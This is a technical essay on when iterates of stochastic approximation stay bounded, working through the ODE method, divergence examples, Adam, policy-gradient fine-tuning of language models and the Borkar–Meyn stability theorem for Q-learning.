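# Boundedness of iterates in stochastic approximation and divergence in policy fine-tuning

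## Noisy updates, their limiting differential equation, and the assumption that iterates stay bounded

Stochastic approximation is a family of iterative methods for finding a point where an unknown function equals zero, using only noisy measurements of the function. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the first such method in 1951. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training neural networks, belongs to this family, with the gradient of the loss as the unknown function. So do many algorithms of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. To prove that such a method converges, mathematicians usually compare the noisy updates with a smooth differential equation and show that the two stay close. The comparison works only while the parameters stay within some bounded region, and many proofs include this as an assumption.

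The assumption has gained practical interest because developers now fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, and some runs fail abruptly. Reward drops and does not recover, or the model moves far from where it started. Whether such a failure is the case that the convergence proofs exclude by assumption depends on what "bounded" refers to.

### The recursion and its assumptions

Let x(n) be the parameter vector after n updates; each such vector is an iterate. The general update is

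x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[h(x(n)) + M(n+1)].

Here a(n) is a positive step size, which machine-learning papers call the learning rate. The drift h(x) is the expected direction of the update at parameter value x, before multiplication by the step size. The noise M(n+1) is the difference between the measured direction and the expected one. In stochastic gradient descent, h is minus the gradient of the loss over all the data, and the noise comes from estimating that gradient on a small batch.

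Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, work under a standard set of conditions. The noise is a martingale-difference sequence: given everything that happened up to update n, the expected value of M(n+1) is zero. The noise can still depend on the past, and its typical size may even grow with the iterate, as long as its expected squared norm, given the past, is at most a constant times 1 + |x(n)|². What it cannot have is a predictable direction. The step sizes satisfy

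Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ a(n)² < ∞,

the Robbins–Monro conditions, which a(n) = 1/(n+1) meets. An infinite sum lets the iterates travel as far as they need to. If the steps added up to 3 and the drift never exceeded 1 in size, the drift could carry an iterate no further than 3 from its start. The finite sum of squares keeps the total variance from the noise finite, provided that the variance of each M(n+1) is itself under control. With unbounded iterates that proviso can fail.

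Recent work relaxes the conditions on the noise. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) allows data from a Markov chain, so successive measurements can depend on one another, as they often do in reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karandikar, Rao and Vidyasagar, 2025) does not require the noise to have finite variance or, in some cases, a finite mean.

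### The ODE method, and where it needs boundedness

Without the noise, the recursion is Euler's method for the differential equation dx/dt = h(x), with a(n) as the length of the nth time step. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that Euler's method tolerates measurement noise well if h is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K, the values of h at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points. The ODE method (for "ordinary differential equation") bases a proof on this resemblance. Borkar and Meyn's version, for an equation whose solutions all tend to a single point x*, is as follows.

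1. Lay the iterates out on a time axis. Put x(n) at time a(0) + … + a(n−1) and join neighbouring iterates by straight lines. Since the steps sum to infinity the axis never ends, and since they shrink, a unit of time contains more and more updates as the run goes on.
2. Cut the axis into windows of length roughly T. At the start of each window, begin a fresh solution of dx/dt = h(x) from the current iterate.
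3. Bound the gap that opens within one window between the path of the iterates and the fresh solution. Euler's discretisation error and the accumulated noise both feed the gap, and an inequality due to Gronwall limits how far the dynamics can magnify them, to a factor of about exp(KT).
4. Show that both errors vanish in late windows.
5. Choose T so long that every solution ends its window within δ/2 of x*. In late windows the gap is also below δ/2, so the iterate ends within δ of x*. For small enough δ, solutions that start that close stay close, and the iterates with them.

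The restarts in step 2 keep errors from compounding. With a single solution started at time zero, the error bound would include a factor of exp(Kt), which grows without bound.

Steps 3 to 5 require bounded iterates because they use a single window length T for every possible starting point. For the drift h(x) = −x, a solution starting at x₀ > δ takes time ln(x₀/δ) to come within δ of zero, so no single T works for all x₀. On a closed and bounded set H, one T is enough, so the proof fixes a bounded path of iterates and picks an H that contains it.

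The discretisation error raises a similar difficulty. *Stabilization of stochastic approximation by step size adaptation* (Kamal, 2010) assumes only that the drift is locally Lipschitz, with a constant that may grow further out. Its error term is the product of that constant, the largest value of |h|, and the sum of the remaining squared steps. On a bounded set the first two factors are finite and the third shrinks to zero, but without a bounded set the product may have no limit.

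Controlling the noise also relies on bounded iterates, because the noise variance may grow with the iterate. If the iterates stay in a bounded set, the variances of the terms a(n)M(n+1) have a finite sum, and a martingale convergence theorem then shows that the sum of the terms converges. The tail of a convergent sum vanishes, so the noise accumulated late in the run is negligible. Kamal makes the dependence on boundedness explicit in a lemma, which proves that the noise sum converges when it includes only updates where the iterate lies in a given bounded set. He also proves that, when the drift points inward far from the origin, the iterates need only return to a bounded set infinitely often, which is a slightly weaker condition than never leaving one.

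Authors who used the ODE method mostly assumed boundedness. Karandikar and colleagues call this a central assumption of that literature and note that the convergence proofs offer no way to verify it. A separate tradition derived boundedness using martingales. Gladyshev showed in 1965 that, under his conditions on drift and noise, a finite sum of squared steps is enough to keep the iterates bounded, and that they converge if the sum of steps is also infinite. But martingale proofs are difficult when the drift has several zeros, a case the ODE method can handle. *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) presents the boundedness assumption as what the ODE method requires in exchange for that generality. The assumption looks hard to avoid for neural networks, whose losses have many stationary points. Borkar and Meyn removed part of the need for it with a theorem that infers boundedness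 from the drift far from the origin. A user can also impose boundedness by projection, which moves any iterate that leaves a chosen set back to the nearest point in the set.

### A drift that points home and iterates that explode

The updates need not follow the differential equation, even with one parameter and no noise. Suppose the drift is h(x) = −x³, which always points towards zero and is stronger further away. The differential equation then has the solution x(t) = x(0)/√(1 + 2x(0)²t), which tends to zero from every start. The table (own arithmetic) compares the updates for a constant step of 0.1 and for a tapering step of 0.1/(n+1), which meets both Robbins–Monro conditions.

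| Updates made | Differential equation from 5, at time 0.1 per update | Constant step, from 5 | Tapering step, from 5 | Constant step, from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.04 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 34.7 | 13.6 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 1.25 | about −4,139 | −70.1 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 1.09 | about 7.1 billion | about 8,556 | −0.84 |

At x = 5 the drift is −125, so a step of 0.1 moves the parameter by −12.5. It overshoots zero and lands at −7.5, farther from zero than it began, where the drift is stronger. *On cubic difference equations with variable coefficients and fading stochastic perturbations* (Baccas, Kelly and Rodkina, 2018) gives the exact threshold for this behaviour. The update multiplies x by 1 − ax², so the size of x shrinks when ax² is below 2, and at exactly 2 the iterate flips sign forever. With a = 0.1 the threshold is about 4.47, so 4 is a safe start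 and 5 is not. Tapering the step size raises the threshold to 6.3, 7.7 and 8.9 over the next three updates, but the iterates grow faster.

If the steps shrink fast enough, the iterates stay bounded from every starting point. Baccas and colleagues show that a schedule such as exp(−3ⁿ) works. But those steps have a finite sum, so the iterates stall before they reach zero. The paper therefore proposes to stop shrinking the steps at a time that depends on the starting point. Kamal adapts the steps more gently, dividing them by a function of the current iterate that grows far from the origin, and proves that only finitely many steps end up different from the original ones. In the example, dividing by 1 + x² would move the iterate from 5 to 4.52 instead of −7.5 (own arithmetic).

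The example has no Lipschitz constant valid on the whole line, since −x³ gets steeper without limit. Its drift is, up to sign, the gradient of an even-degree polynomial. Borkar and Meyn mention such drifts but leave the boundedness of the iterates for separate proof.

Noise adds to the risk because it can push an iterate from a safe start past the threshold for divergence. Numerical analysts have studied the same drift with Gaussian noise scaled by the square root of the step rather than by the step itself. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, cite a 2002 result of Mattingly, Stuart and Higham that, for every fixed step size, the iterates have a positive probability of growing at least as fast as 2ⁿ. Each update draws fresh noise with some minimum chance of starting such an escape, so an infinite run with a constant step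 explodes with probability one (own inference). Over a fixed length of time, however, explosions become rare as the step shrinks. Johnston (2026), in *Ignoring Blow-Ups for Approximations*, proves for a wide class of drifts, including this one, that their probability falls exponentially in a power of 1/step. Discarding the exploding paths restores convergence.

### Fine-tuning as the same recursion

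A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a real-valued score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i))/Σ exp(z(j)). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a softmax policy whose actions are tokens.

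Policy-gradient methods change the parameters to raise expected reward. The model samples a response y with reward R(y), and the update moves the parameters along R(y) times the gradient of log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of y under the current policy. Averaged over responses, this direction is the gradient of expected reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from R(y) usually makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage.

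Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference. It is the expected value of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses y drawn from the current policy. It equals zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that are rare under the reference.

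In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to maximise the reward model's score, usually minus a multiple of the KL divergence. The classic algorithm for this last stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, which takes several gradient steps on each batch of sampled responses. For each token, PPO tracks the ratio of the current probability to the probability at sampling time. It clips this ratio so that, once the ratio leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves that token's term in the objective. A second network, the value model, supplies the baseline for computing the advantage.

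Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. With that division, in a group of four with one correct answer (reward 1) and three wrong ones (reward 0), the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58 (own arithmetic).

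Policy fine-tuning fits this recursion, though only loosely in several places. The iterate x(n) is the vector of network weights, a(n) is the learning rate, h(x) is the update direction at weights x averaged over prompts and sampled responses, and M(n+1) is the difference between the batch's update direction and that average.

Learning rates in fine-tuning often stay near a constant, so the squared steps would not have a finite sum if training continued forever. With a constant step, even the best-behaved drift does not guarantee bounded iterates in the strict sense. Borkar and Meyn show that, for h(x) = −(x − x*) with step α and independent noise of variance σ², the mean squared error settles at no more than ασ²/(2 − α), or about 0.05 for α = 0.1 and σ = 1. If the noise is Gaussian, however, ever larger draws keep occurring, so the distance from x* is unbounded over an infinite run with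 probability one (own remark). A bounded mean square is therefore a more useful requirement for constant steps.

Another difference is that most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) shows that Adam also has a limiting differential equation, which its iterates closely follow for small steps. The right-hand side of this equation changes with time, and the paper needs a stability condition to show where the iterates end up. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) replaces the negative gradient with an "Adam vector field", whose zeros are typically not zeros of the gradient.

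Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) show in *Adam symmetry theorem* that, for a quadratic loss on data that take two values, Adam with suitably shrinking steps converges to the minimiser if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. For example, if the data are 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges to the minimiser, 0.1, but Adam does not. Their error bound for general strongly convex losses assumes that the iterates stay bounded, which they describe as known for Adam only in certain simple quadratic problems.

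Adam rules out an explosion like the cubic one, where each jump is much larger than the last, because it limits the size of each update. With its usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95, no parameter can move by more than about 1.17 learning rates in one update, however large the gradient (own calculation, from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality; with 0.999 as the second constant, the limit is about 7.3). Parameters can still go to infinity slowly, since the steps may add up without limit. But in a run of 1,000 updates at a learning rate of one in a million, a parameter moves by at most about 0.0012 with the first pair of constants, so it would be odd to describe the failure of such a run as parameters going to infinity.

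The gradients are also biased. Ratio clipping, taking further steps on a batch after the policy has moved, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation all make the average update differ from the gradient of expected reward. The recursion keeps the same form, because a bias that depends only on x becomes part of the drift. But the long-run behavior of the differential equation is harder to determine. If the drift is not a gradient, there may be no function that decreases along its solutions, and they may cycle. When the update also depends on an older policy or on Adam's running averages, the state must include them for the expected direction to be a function of the state alone.

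### Four quantities that may or may not be bounded

The theory assumes that, with probability one, the largest parameter norm over the whole infinite run is finite. Reports of unstable fine-tuning usually concern other properties, and when one of these properties implies another, the converse usually does not hold.

If the parameters stay bounded and the network depends continuously on them, the logits on any finite set of texts also stay bounded. The converse is false, because parameters can grow without changing the network's outputs. For example, in a network with two successive linear layers, multiplying the first layer's weights by a constant and dividing the second layer's by the same constant leaves every output unchanged.

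Token probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and they can converge even while the logits diverge. With two tokens whose logits differ by z, the favoured token has probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is about 0.99995 when z is 10 and approaches 1 only as z goes to infinity. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

The KL divergence from the reference is also bounded if responses have a maximum length and the reference gives each one a positive probability. It is at most ln(1/p), where p is the smallest probability the reference gives any response. If the policy chooses a single token and the reference gives every token at least a 1% chance, the bound is ln 100, about 4.6, even if the policy's logits go to infinity. For a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a reference probability of at least one in a million, the bound is about 13,800 (own arithmetic). A policy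 could be writing gibberish while its KL divergence is only a small fraction of that bound.

### What a failed run is evidence of

Boundedness is a property of an infinite run. A run that stops after finitely many updates, with finite values throughout, has a largest norm, so it cannot strictly violate the assumption. This is true even of the cubic example, which overflows double-precision numbers at the eighth update (own arithmetic), because the overflow comes from the number format and the exact values are still finite. A finite run whose values stay moderate doesn't show that the assumption holds, either. Hutzenthaler and colleagues ran ten simulations of a related equation at each of five noise levels, with 100,000 paths per simulation. All ten overflowed at the highest level, five at the next, and none at the three lower levels, although their theorem applies at every level.

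A failed run is better treated as evidence about the drift, the noise or the step size. The differential equation suggests a way to tell them apart: rerun from a checkpoint before the failure with a smaller step. In the cubic example, a constant step of 0.05 takes x from 5 to −1.25 and then towards zero, so overshooting caused the failure. If a fine-tuning run fails again after about the same total of step sizes, which means twice as many updates at half the learning rate, the drift probably leads to the failure and a smaller step only delays it. A larger batch can test for noise in the same way, since it reduces the variance of M(n+1) and, for a simple average over independent samples, leaves h unchanged.

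## Tabular Q-learning: boundedness proved by the Borkar–Meyn theorem

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Its tabular form is for problems with finitely many states and actions, and it stores one number, Q(s, u), for each state s and action u. This number estimates the total reward from taking u in s and choosing the best actions from then on. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The iterate is the whole table, so a problem with 10 states and 4 actions has an iterate of 40 numbers.

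When action u leads from s to a next state s′, the update is

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + a(n)[r(s, u) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, u)],

where r(s, u) is the reward and the maximum runs over the actions b. The old entry moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and that value comes from the same table. An entry that is too high can therefore push up other entries, so it isn't obvious that the table stays bounded. Borkar and Meyn prove that it does, as an application of a general theorem about drifts far from the origin.

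### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Far from the origin, constants and slowly growing terms contribute little to the drift. The drift at infinity keeps only the rest:

h_inf(x) = lim h(cx)/c as c → ∞.

For h(x) = 5 − 2x + sin x, the quotient h(cx)/c is 5/c − 2x + sin(cx)/c, which tends to −2x as c → ∞. Apart from its conditions on the step sizes, the theorem has three assumptions.

1. The drift h is Lipschitz.
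2. The limit h_inf(x) exists for every x, and the origin is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of dx/dt = h_inf(x). In other words, solutions that start close to the origin stay close and tend to it.
3. The noise meets the usual conditions: it is a martingale-difference sequence, and its variance grows at most quadratically with the iterate.

The origin is the equilibrium of the scaled equation. It usually differs from the zero of h, the point the algorithm is meant to find, which is about 2.7 in the example above.

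If the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions and never exceed 1, the iterates are bounded with probability one from every starting point. The conclusion is weaker if the step sizes stay above some positive constant. In that case, there is a threshold α* such that, if all step sizes are below it, the mean square E|x(n)|² eventually stays below a bound that does not depend on the starting point.

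Neither kind of boundedness implies the other. The earlier case of a constant step with Gaussian noise has a bounded mean square but unbounded runs. The reverse also happens. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* constructs a one-parameter algorithm with drift −x and noise that depends on the state of a simulated queue. Its iterates converge to zero with probability one, and yet their mean square tends to infinity when the load on the queue is high enough. (This noise is not a martingale-difference sequence, so the example does not contradict the theorem.)

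Boundedness with probability one also does not limit how large the iterates may get. Take h(x) = −30x without noise, and steps a(n) = 1/(n+1). All the assumptions hold, but each update multiplies x by 1 − 30a(n), which is larger than 1 in size until the step falls to 1/15. By then x has grown about 78-million-fold, and the later steps bring it back to zero (own arithmetic). The example also shows the role of the Lipschitz condition. For the drift −30x, the iterates shrink once the step size is below a threshold that is the same at every x, and steps that decrease to zero always reach it. For the cubic drift −x³, this threshold falls as x grows, and the iterates can grow so fast that the step size never gets below it.

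If the original equation dx/dt = h(x) also has a single equilibrium x* that attracts every solution, the iterates converge to x* under tapering steps. With non-vanishing steps no larger than α, the long-run probability that the iterates are more than a given distance from x* is at most a constant times α. Boundedness does not require a single equilibrium. The drift h(x) = 3 tanh(x) − x has three zeros, but its h_inf is −x, so the iterates stay bounded whichever zero they approach (own example).

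The limit h_inf may also fail to exist. For this case, Borkar and Meyn give a substitute condition on the rescaled drifts h_r(x) = h(rx)/r. For all large enough r, every solution of dx/dt = h_r(x) that starts at norm 1 must be within norm 1/2 after a fixed time and remain there. For example, the drift −x(2 + sin ln(1 + |x|)) has no limit under scaling because the sine keeps oscillating, but it satisfies the condition because it always pulls inward at a rate of at least 1 (own example).

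### Why a large iterate shrinks

Rescaling the iterates lets the ODE method prove boundedness without assuming it, even though the method ordinarily uses bounded iterates to control the noise.

1. Cut the time axis into windows of length about T. Let r be the norm of the iterate at the start of a window, or 1 if the norm is smaller, and divide every iterate in the window by r. The rescaled path then starts each window with norm at most 1.
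2. The rescaled iterates follow a recursion of the same form, with drift h_r and noise M(n+1)/r. The Lipschitz constant does not change. Since the path starts each window at norm 1 or less and has only a fixed length of time in which to grow, its mean square stays below a constant, and so does the variance of the rescaled noise.
3. With tapering steps, the sum of a(n) times the rescaled noise therefore converges with probability one. The noise within a late window is negligible, and the rescaled path stays close to the solution of dx/dt = h_r(x) from the same start.
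4. For large r, h_r is close to h_inf, whose solutions tend to the origin. So there are a T and an R such that, whenever r is at least R, every solution that starts with norm at most 1 has norm at most 1/4 between times T and T + 1.
5. Once the gap from step 3 is below 1/4, a window that starts at norm r ≥ R ends at norm r/2 or less.

An iterate that is beyond R at the start of a late window therefore halves in every window until it is back within R. An iterate that starts a window within R can grow beyond it during that window, but only by a bounded factor, because the rescaled path is bounded. The early windows contain finitely many updates, so they cannot make the supremum infinite.

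Step 4 requires a single T that works for every starting point, whatever its direction or distance from the origin. Such a T exists because h_inf(cx) = c·h_inf(x) for every positive c, so any solution multiplied by a positive constant is also a solution. If every solution that starts in a small ball around the origin halves its distance from the origin within time T, then so does every solution that starts elsewhere, and each keeps halving. Asymptotic stability near the origin therefore implies exponential decay everywhere.

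When the step sizes do not shrink to zero, the noise within a window persists. The mean squared gap between the path and the solution is at most a constant times the largest step size. If that step size is small enough, the mean square at the end of a window is at most a constant plus half the mean square at the start. The mean square therefore stays bounded for all time, though the argument does not bound individual paths.

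### Rewards vanish under scaling and a contraction remains

In the version of Q-learning that Borkar and Meyn analyse first, each update changes every entry of the table and draws a fresh simulated next state for each pair. They minimise costs, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. In terms of rewards, the drift for the entry (s, u) is

h(Q)(s, u) = r(s, u) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, u) max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, u),

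where the sum runs over next states s′ and p(s′ | s, u) is their probability. Replacing Q with cQ and dividing by c turns the reward into r(s, u)/c, which vanishes as c grows. The other terms do not change, since the maximum of a table multiplied by c is c times the old maximum. So h_inf is the drift of the same problem with every reward set to zero.

With zero rewards, the correct table is zero everywhere, and solutions of dQ/dt = h_inf(Q) converge to it. Let m be the largest absolute value in the table. The discounted average of maxima in h_inf(Q) has absolute value at most γm, so an entry of size m moves towards zero at a speed of at least (1 − γ)m. Hence m decays at least as fast as exp(−(1 − γ)t). This works because the map from a table to its targets is a contraction in the maximum norm, meaning that if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their targets differ by at most γd.

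The remaining assumptions are easy to check. The drift is Lipschitz because taking a maximum and averaging do not enlarge differences. The noise in an entry is γ times the difference between max_b Q(s′, b) at the sampled next state and its expected value. The noise has mean zero given the past because each next state is freshly simulated. Its variance is at most γ²m², so it grows at most quadratically with the size of the table's entries. The table therefore stays bounded under tapering steps, and it converges to the optimal values because the equation with rewards has a single equilibrium that attracts every solution.

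The smallest case has one state, one action, a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9. The table is a single number q, and

h(q) = 1 + 0.9q − q = 1 − 0.1q, h_inf(q) = −0.1q.

The equilibrium is 10, the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, while the equilibrium of h_inf is zero. The next table (own arithmetic) compares solutions of the differential equation over 20 units of time, from several starting values, with the shrinkage that h_inf predicts.

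| Start | Value after time 20 | Value divided by start | Prediction from h_inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144 | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 0.222 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 11.4 | 0.568 | 0.135 |

The prediction is close when the solution starts at 1,000, where the reward hardly matters, but poor when it starts at 20, because the solution approaches 10 rather than zero. For a window of length 20, the factor of 1/4 that step 4 of the proof requires holds for starting values of about 75 and above, so R is about 75. Below R, the proof does not use any shrinkage.

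Boundedness has a much shorter proof for discounted Q-learning with rewards of size at most r_max (own argument). If the step size is at most 1, each updated entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target. When every entry is at most r_max/(1 − γ) in size, every target is at most r_max + γr_max/(1 − γ) = r_max/(1 − γ), so the updated entries stay within the same bound. If the table starts outside this bound, the size of its largest entry still cannot grow. The argument doesn't depend on the randomness or the order of updates, but it requires every entry to be a separate parameter. With linear features, an update for one state also changes the values of others, and the weights can diverge.

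The theorem is more useful for problems without discounting, where the short proof fails because r_max/(1 − γ) is infinite. Average-reward Q-learning is such a problem. It aims to maximize the long-run reward per step, with γ = 1. The algorithm subtracts one fixed entry, Q(s₀, u₀), from every target, because otherwise a constant could build up in all the entries. Borkar and Meyn check that h_inf again has the form of the drift without rewards and that its origin is stable, provided that every fixed policy has a unique long-run distribution over states. In the one-state case, the drift becomes 1 + q − q − q = 1 − q, and q converges to the average reward of 1 (own example).

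### Data from a single trajectory

An agent acting in a real environment cannot draw a fresh next state for every state-action pair. Its next observation depends on its current state, so its next update deviates predictably from the long-run average, and the noise is no longer a martingale-difference sequence. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics* describes the martingale condition as holding for tabular Q-learning and only a few other very special cases, and replaces it with assumptions on the Markov chain that produces the data. Roughly, some function of the chain's state must fall on average by a fixed fraction whenever the chain is outside a certain small set. The factor by which the update can amplify a difference between two iterates may depend on the data, but it must also have a bounded eighth moment.

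Liu and colleagues, who extended the theorem to such data in their 2025 paper, reduce the eighth moment to a second moment under the same kind of drift condition. They also give an alternative that requires no drift condition. Write the update direction as H(x, Y), where Y is the current data, and let h(x) be its long-run average. Their alternative asks that

a(n) Σ [g(Y_i) − E g] → 0,

where the sum runs over the first n observations and g stands for H at a fixed x, or for one of the functions that bound how fast H varies. For steps proportional to 1/n, this is the law of large numbers, which holds for any finite chain that can get from every state to every other. For steps that shrink more slowly, such as n^(−0.7), a stronger law about the size of the fluctuations is enough.

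The weaker condition matters for algorithms with eligibility traces, running records of recently visited states that let a reward update all their values at once. When the agent learns about one way of acting from data produced by another, the traces contain products of probability ratios and can be unbounded with infinite variance. The drift condition and the moment bounds then fail, but a law of large numbers still holds. In a slightly stricter form, the stronger assumptions of the 2021 paper give bounded fourth moments and a central limit theorem for the error, neither of which follows from the law of large numbers alone.

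An earlier extension by Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2018) handles dependent data by allowing for the worst case. It replaces the single direction h_inf(x) with the set of directions that any data could produce at infinity, together with their averages. This set defines a differential inclusion, an equation whose right-hand side is a set. The inclusion has many solutions from each starting point because the direction may change at every moment. The theorem assumes that the inclusion is stable, so even the least favourable sequence of data must bring solutions back toward the origin.

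This is a severe requirement. Suppose the update direction is −3x or +x with equal probability (own example). The average is −x, which satisfies the Borkar–Meyn criterion, but one solution of the inclusion always follows +x and goes to infinity. Liu and colleagues point out that many reinforcement-learning algorithms likewise have update directions that behave well only on average, and they know of no standard algorithm to which the worst-case theorem has been applied. An application would be more natural where an adversary actually chooses the data.

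### Updating one entry at a time

An agent following a trajectory also updates only the entry for the state–action pair it has just visited. Borkar and Meyn cover such asynchronous updates in a further theorem, which allows delays when processors holding different entries exchange values. They omit most of the proof because of its length and sketch only one point where it differs from the synchronous case. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024) report in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the original convergence proof for average-reward Q-learning relied on this unproven theorem, and that two later papers by Wan, Sutton and Abhishek Naik contained an incorrect argument for boundedness. A proof by Bhatnagar filled part of the gap in Borkar and Meyn's proof, but it assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1 + |x(n)|, which excludes Gaussian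 noise, for example.

Yu, Wan and Sutton (2023), in *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays*, gave a proof that needs only the usual bound on the noise variance and allows biased updates if the bias becomes negligible relative to 1 + |x(n)|. The 2024 paper relaxes the variance bound further. Both papers leave out communication delays, so their proofs do not cover the full setting of the original theorem, which includes delays and general noise.

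The asynchronous theorem has conditions on timing, because a drift that is stable when all components move at the same speed can become unstable when their speeds differ. For example, the solutions of dx/dt = x − 4y and dy/dt = 2x − 3y spiral into the origin, but they spiral outwards if the right-hand side of the first equation is multiplied by four (own example). An algorithm that updated x four times as often as y, with the same step size, would produce this effect.

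The remedy is to base each component's step size on its own update count, so that a component that has had k updates uses the step a(k). With a(k) proportional to 1/k, a component that receives a quarter as many updates as another takes steps about four times as large, and their speeds even out over a long stretch. The limiting equation is then dx/dt = h(x)/d for d components, which has the same paths as the original equation but follows them more slowly. With steps k^(−0.7), however, the less frequently updated component would still move at only about two-thirds of the other's speed (own arithmetic). The conditions in both papers by Yu and colleagues exclude such steps and require every component to receive at least a fixed positive fraction of the updates in the long run.

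Discounted Q-learning does not need these timing conditions. Its contraction is in the maximum norm, which treats each entry separately, so updating some entries faster than others cannot turn an inward drift into an outward one. Average-reward Q-learning generally has no such contraction, so the timing conditions matter there.

### Lyapunov functions and the speed of convergence

Vidyasagar (2023), in *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods*, derives boundedness without windows or rescaling. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from a chosen equilibrium that does not increase along solutions of dx/dt = h(x). V must lie between two multiples of the squared distance and have bounded second derivatives. Expanding V to second order over one update produces three kinds of terms. The drift term is zero or negative, the noise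 term has expected value zero, and the second-order terms are at most a constant times a(n)²(1 + V). So, given the past,

E[V(x(n+1))] ≤ (1 + c·a(n)²)V(x(n)) + c·a(n)²

for some constant c. If the squared steps have a finite sum, the total possible growth is finite, and a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund shows that V converges with probability one. The iterates are therefore bounded. As in Gladyshev's theorem, the sum of the steps themselves matters only for convergence.

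This method covers some cases that the Borkar–Meyn criterion does not, because it only requires that V not increase. For example, if h(x) = 0, the updates are pure noise and h_inf is also zero, so the origin is not an attractor and the criterion fails. V = |x|² still satisfies this method's conditions, and the iterates stay bounded (own example). Failing the Borkar–Meyn criterion therefore does not prove divergence.

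The difficulty is finding V. Vidyasagar shows that a suitable V exists when the equilibrium attracts all solutions exponentially fast and the drift is twice differentiable, with second derivatives that shrink at least in inverse proportion to the distance from the equilibrium. The maximum in Q-learning is not differentiable where two actions tie, so this theorem does not apply unless each state has only one action. The squared maximum norm, the obvious candidate for V, is not differentiable everywhere either.

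Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, get around this problem by smoothing the norm with a Moreau envelope. The envelope replaces the squared norm at x with the smallest value, over all points v, of half the squared norm of v plus a penalty for the distance from v to x. If the smoothing is slight enough, a contraction in the original norm still makes the envelope decrease. They then add a correction that cancels the predictable part of Markovian noise. For step sizes proportional to n^(−η), with η between 1/2 and 1, the squared error falls faster than n^(−ζ) with probability 1, for any ζ below 2η − 1. The best previous result that covered both Markovian data and contractions in any norm required η above 2/3 and allowed ζ only up to 1.5η − 1. At η = 0.8, the limit on ζ rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

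For steps α/(n+1), the limit on ζ is the smaller of 1 and 2(1 − κ)α, where κ is the contraction factor. In the one-state example κ is 0.9, so α = 1 guarantees only exponents below 0.2. Actual convergence is also slow. Starting from q = 0, the estimate is only about 7.65 after a million updates, while the correct value is 10 (own arithmetic). With α = 5, the limit reaches 1, and the error after a million updates is about 0.006. A bounded, convergent algorithm can therefore look as if it has stalled at the wrong value.

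### What a neural network policy would have to satisfy

None of these results applies directly to fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning. A small example shows which conditions cause problems. The calculations here and in the rest of this discussion are my own, except where I cite a source. Let a policy choose between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and let the difference between their logits be the product vw of two weights, as in a network with two linear layers. The expected reward is p = 1/(1 + exp(−vw)), and the drift is its gradient, p(1 − p) times the vector (w, v).

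This drift is not Lipschitz. The logit difference is 1 both at v = 100, w = 0.01 and at v = 1,000, w = 0.001, so the network computes the same policy at both points. But the slope of the drift's second component with respect to w is about −908 at the first point and about −90,800 at the second. The drift at infinity exists but is zero wherever v and w are both non-zero, because p(1 − p) then decays exponentially as v and w are scaled up, so the origin is not asymptotically stable under it. Even a softmax policy with a single layer of weights has a drift at infinity that is zero in most directions.

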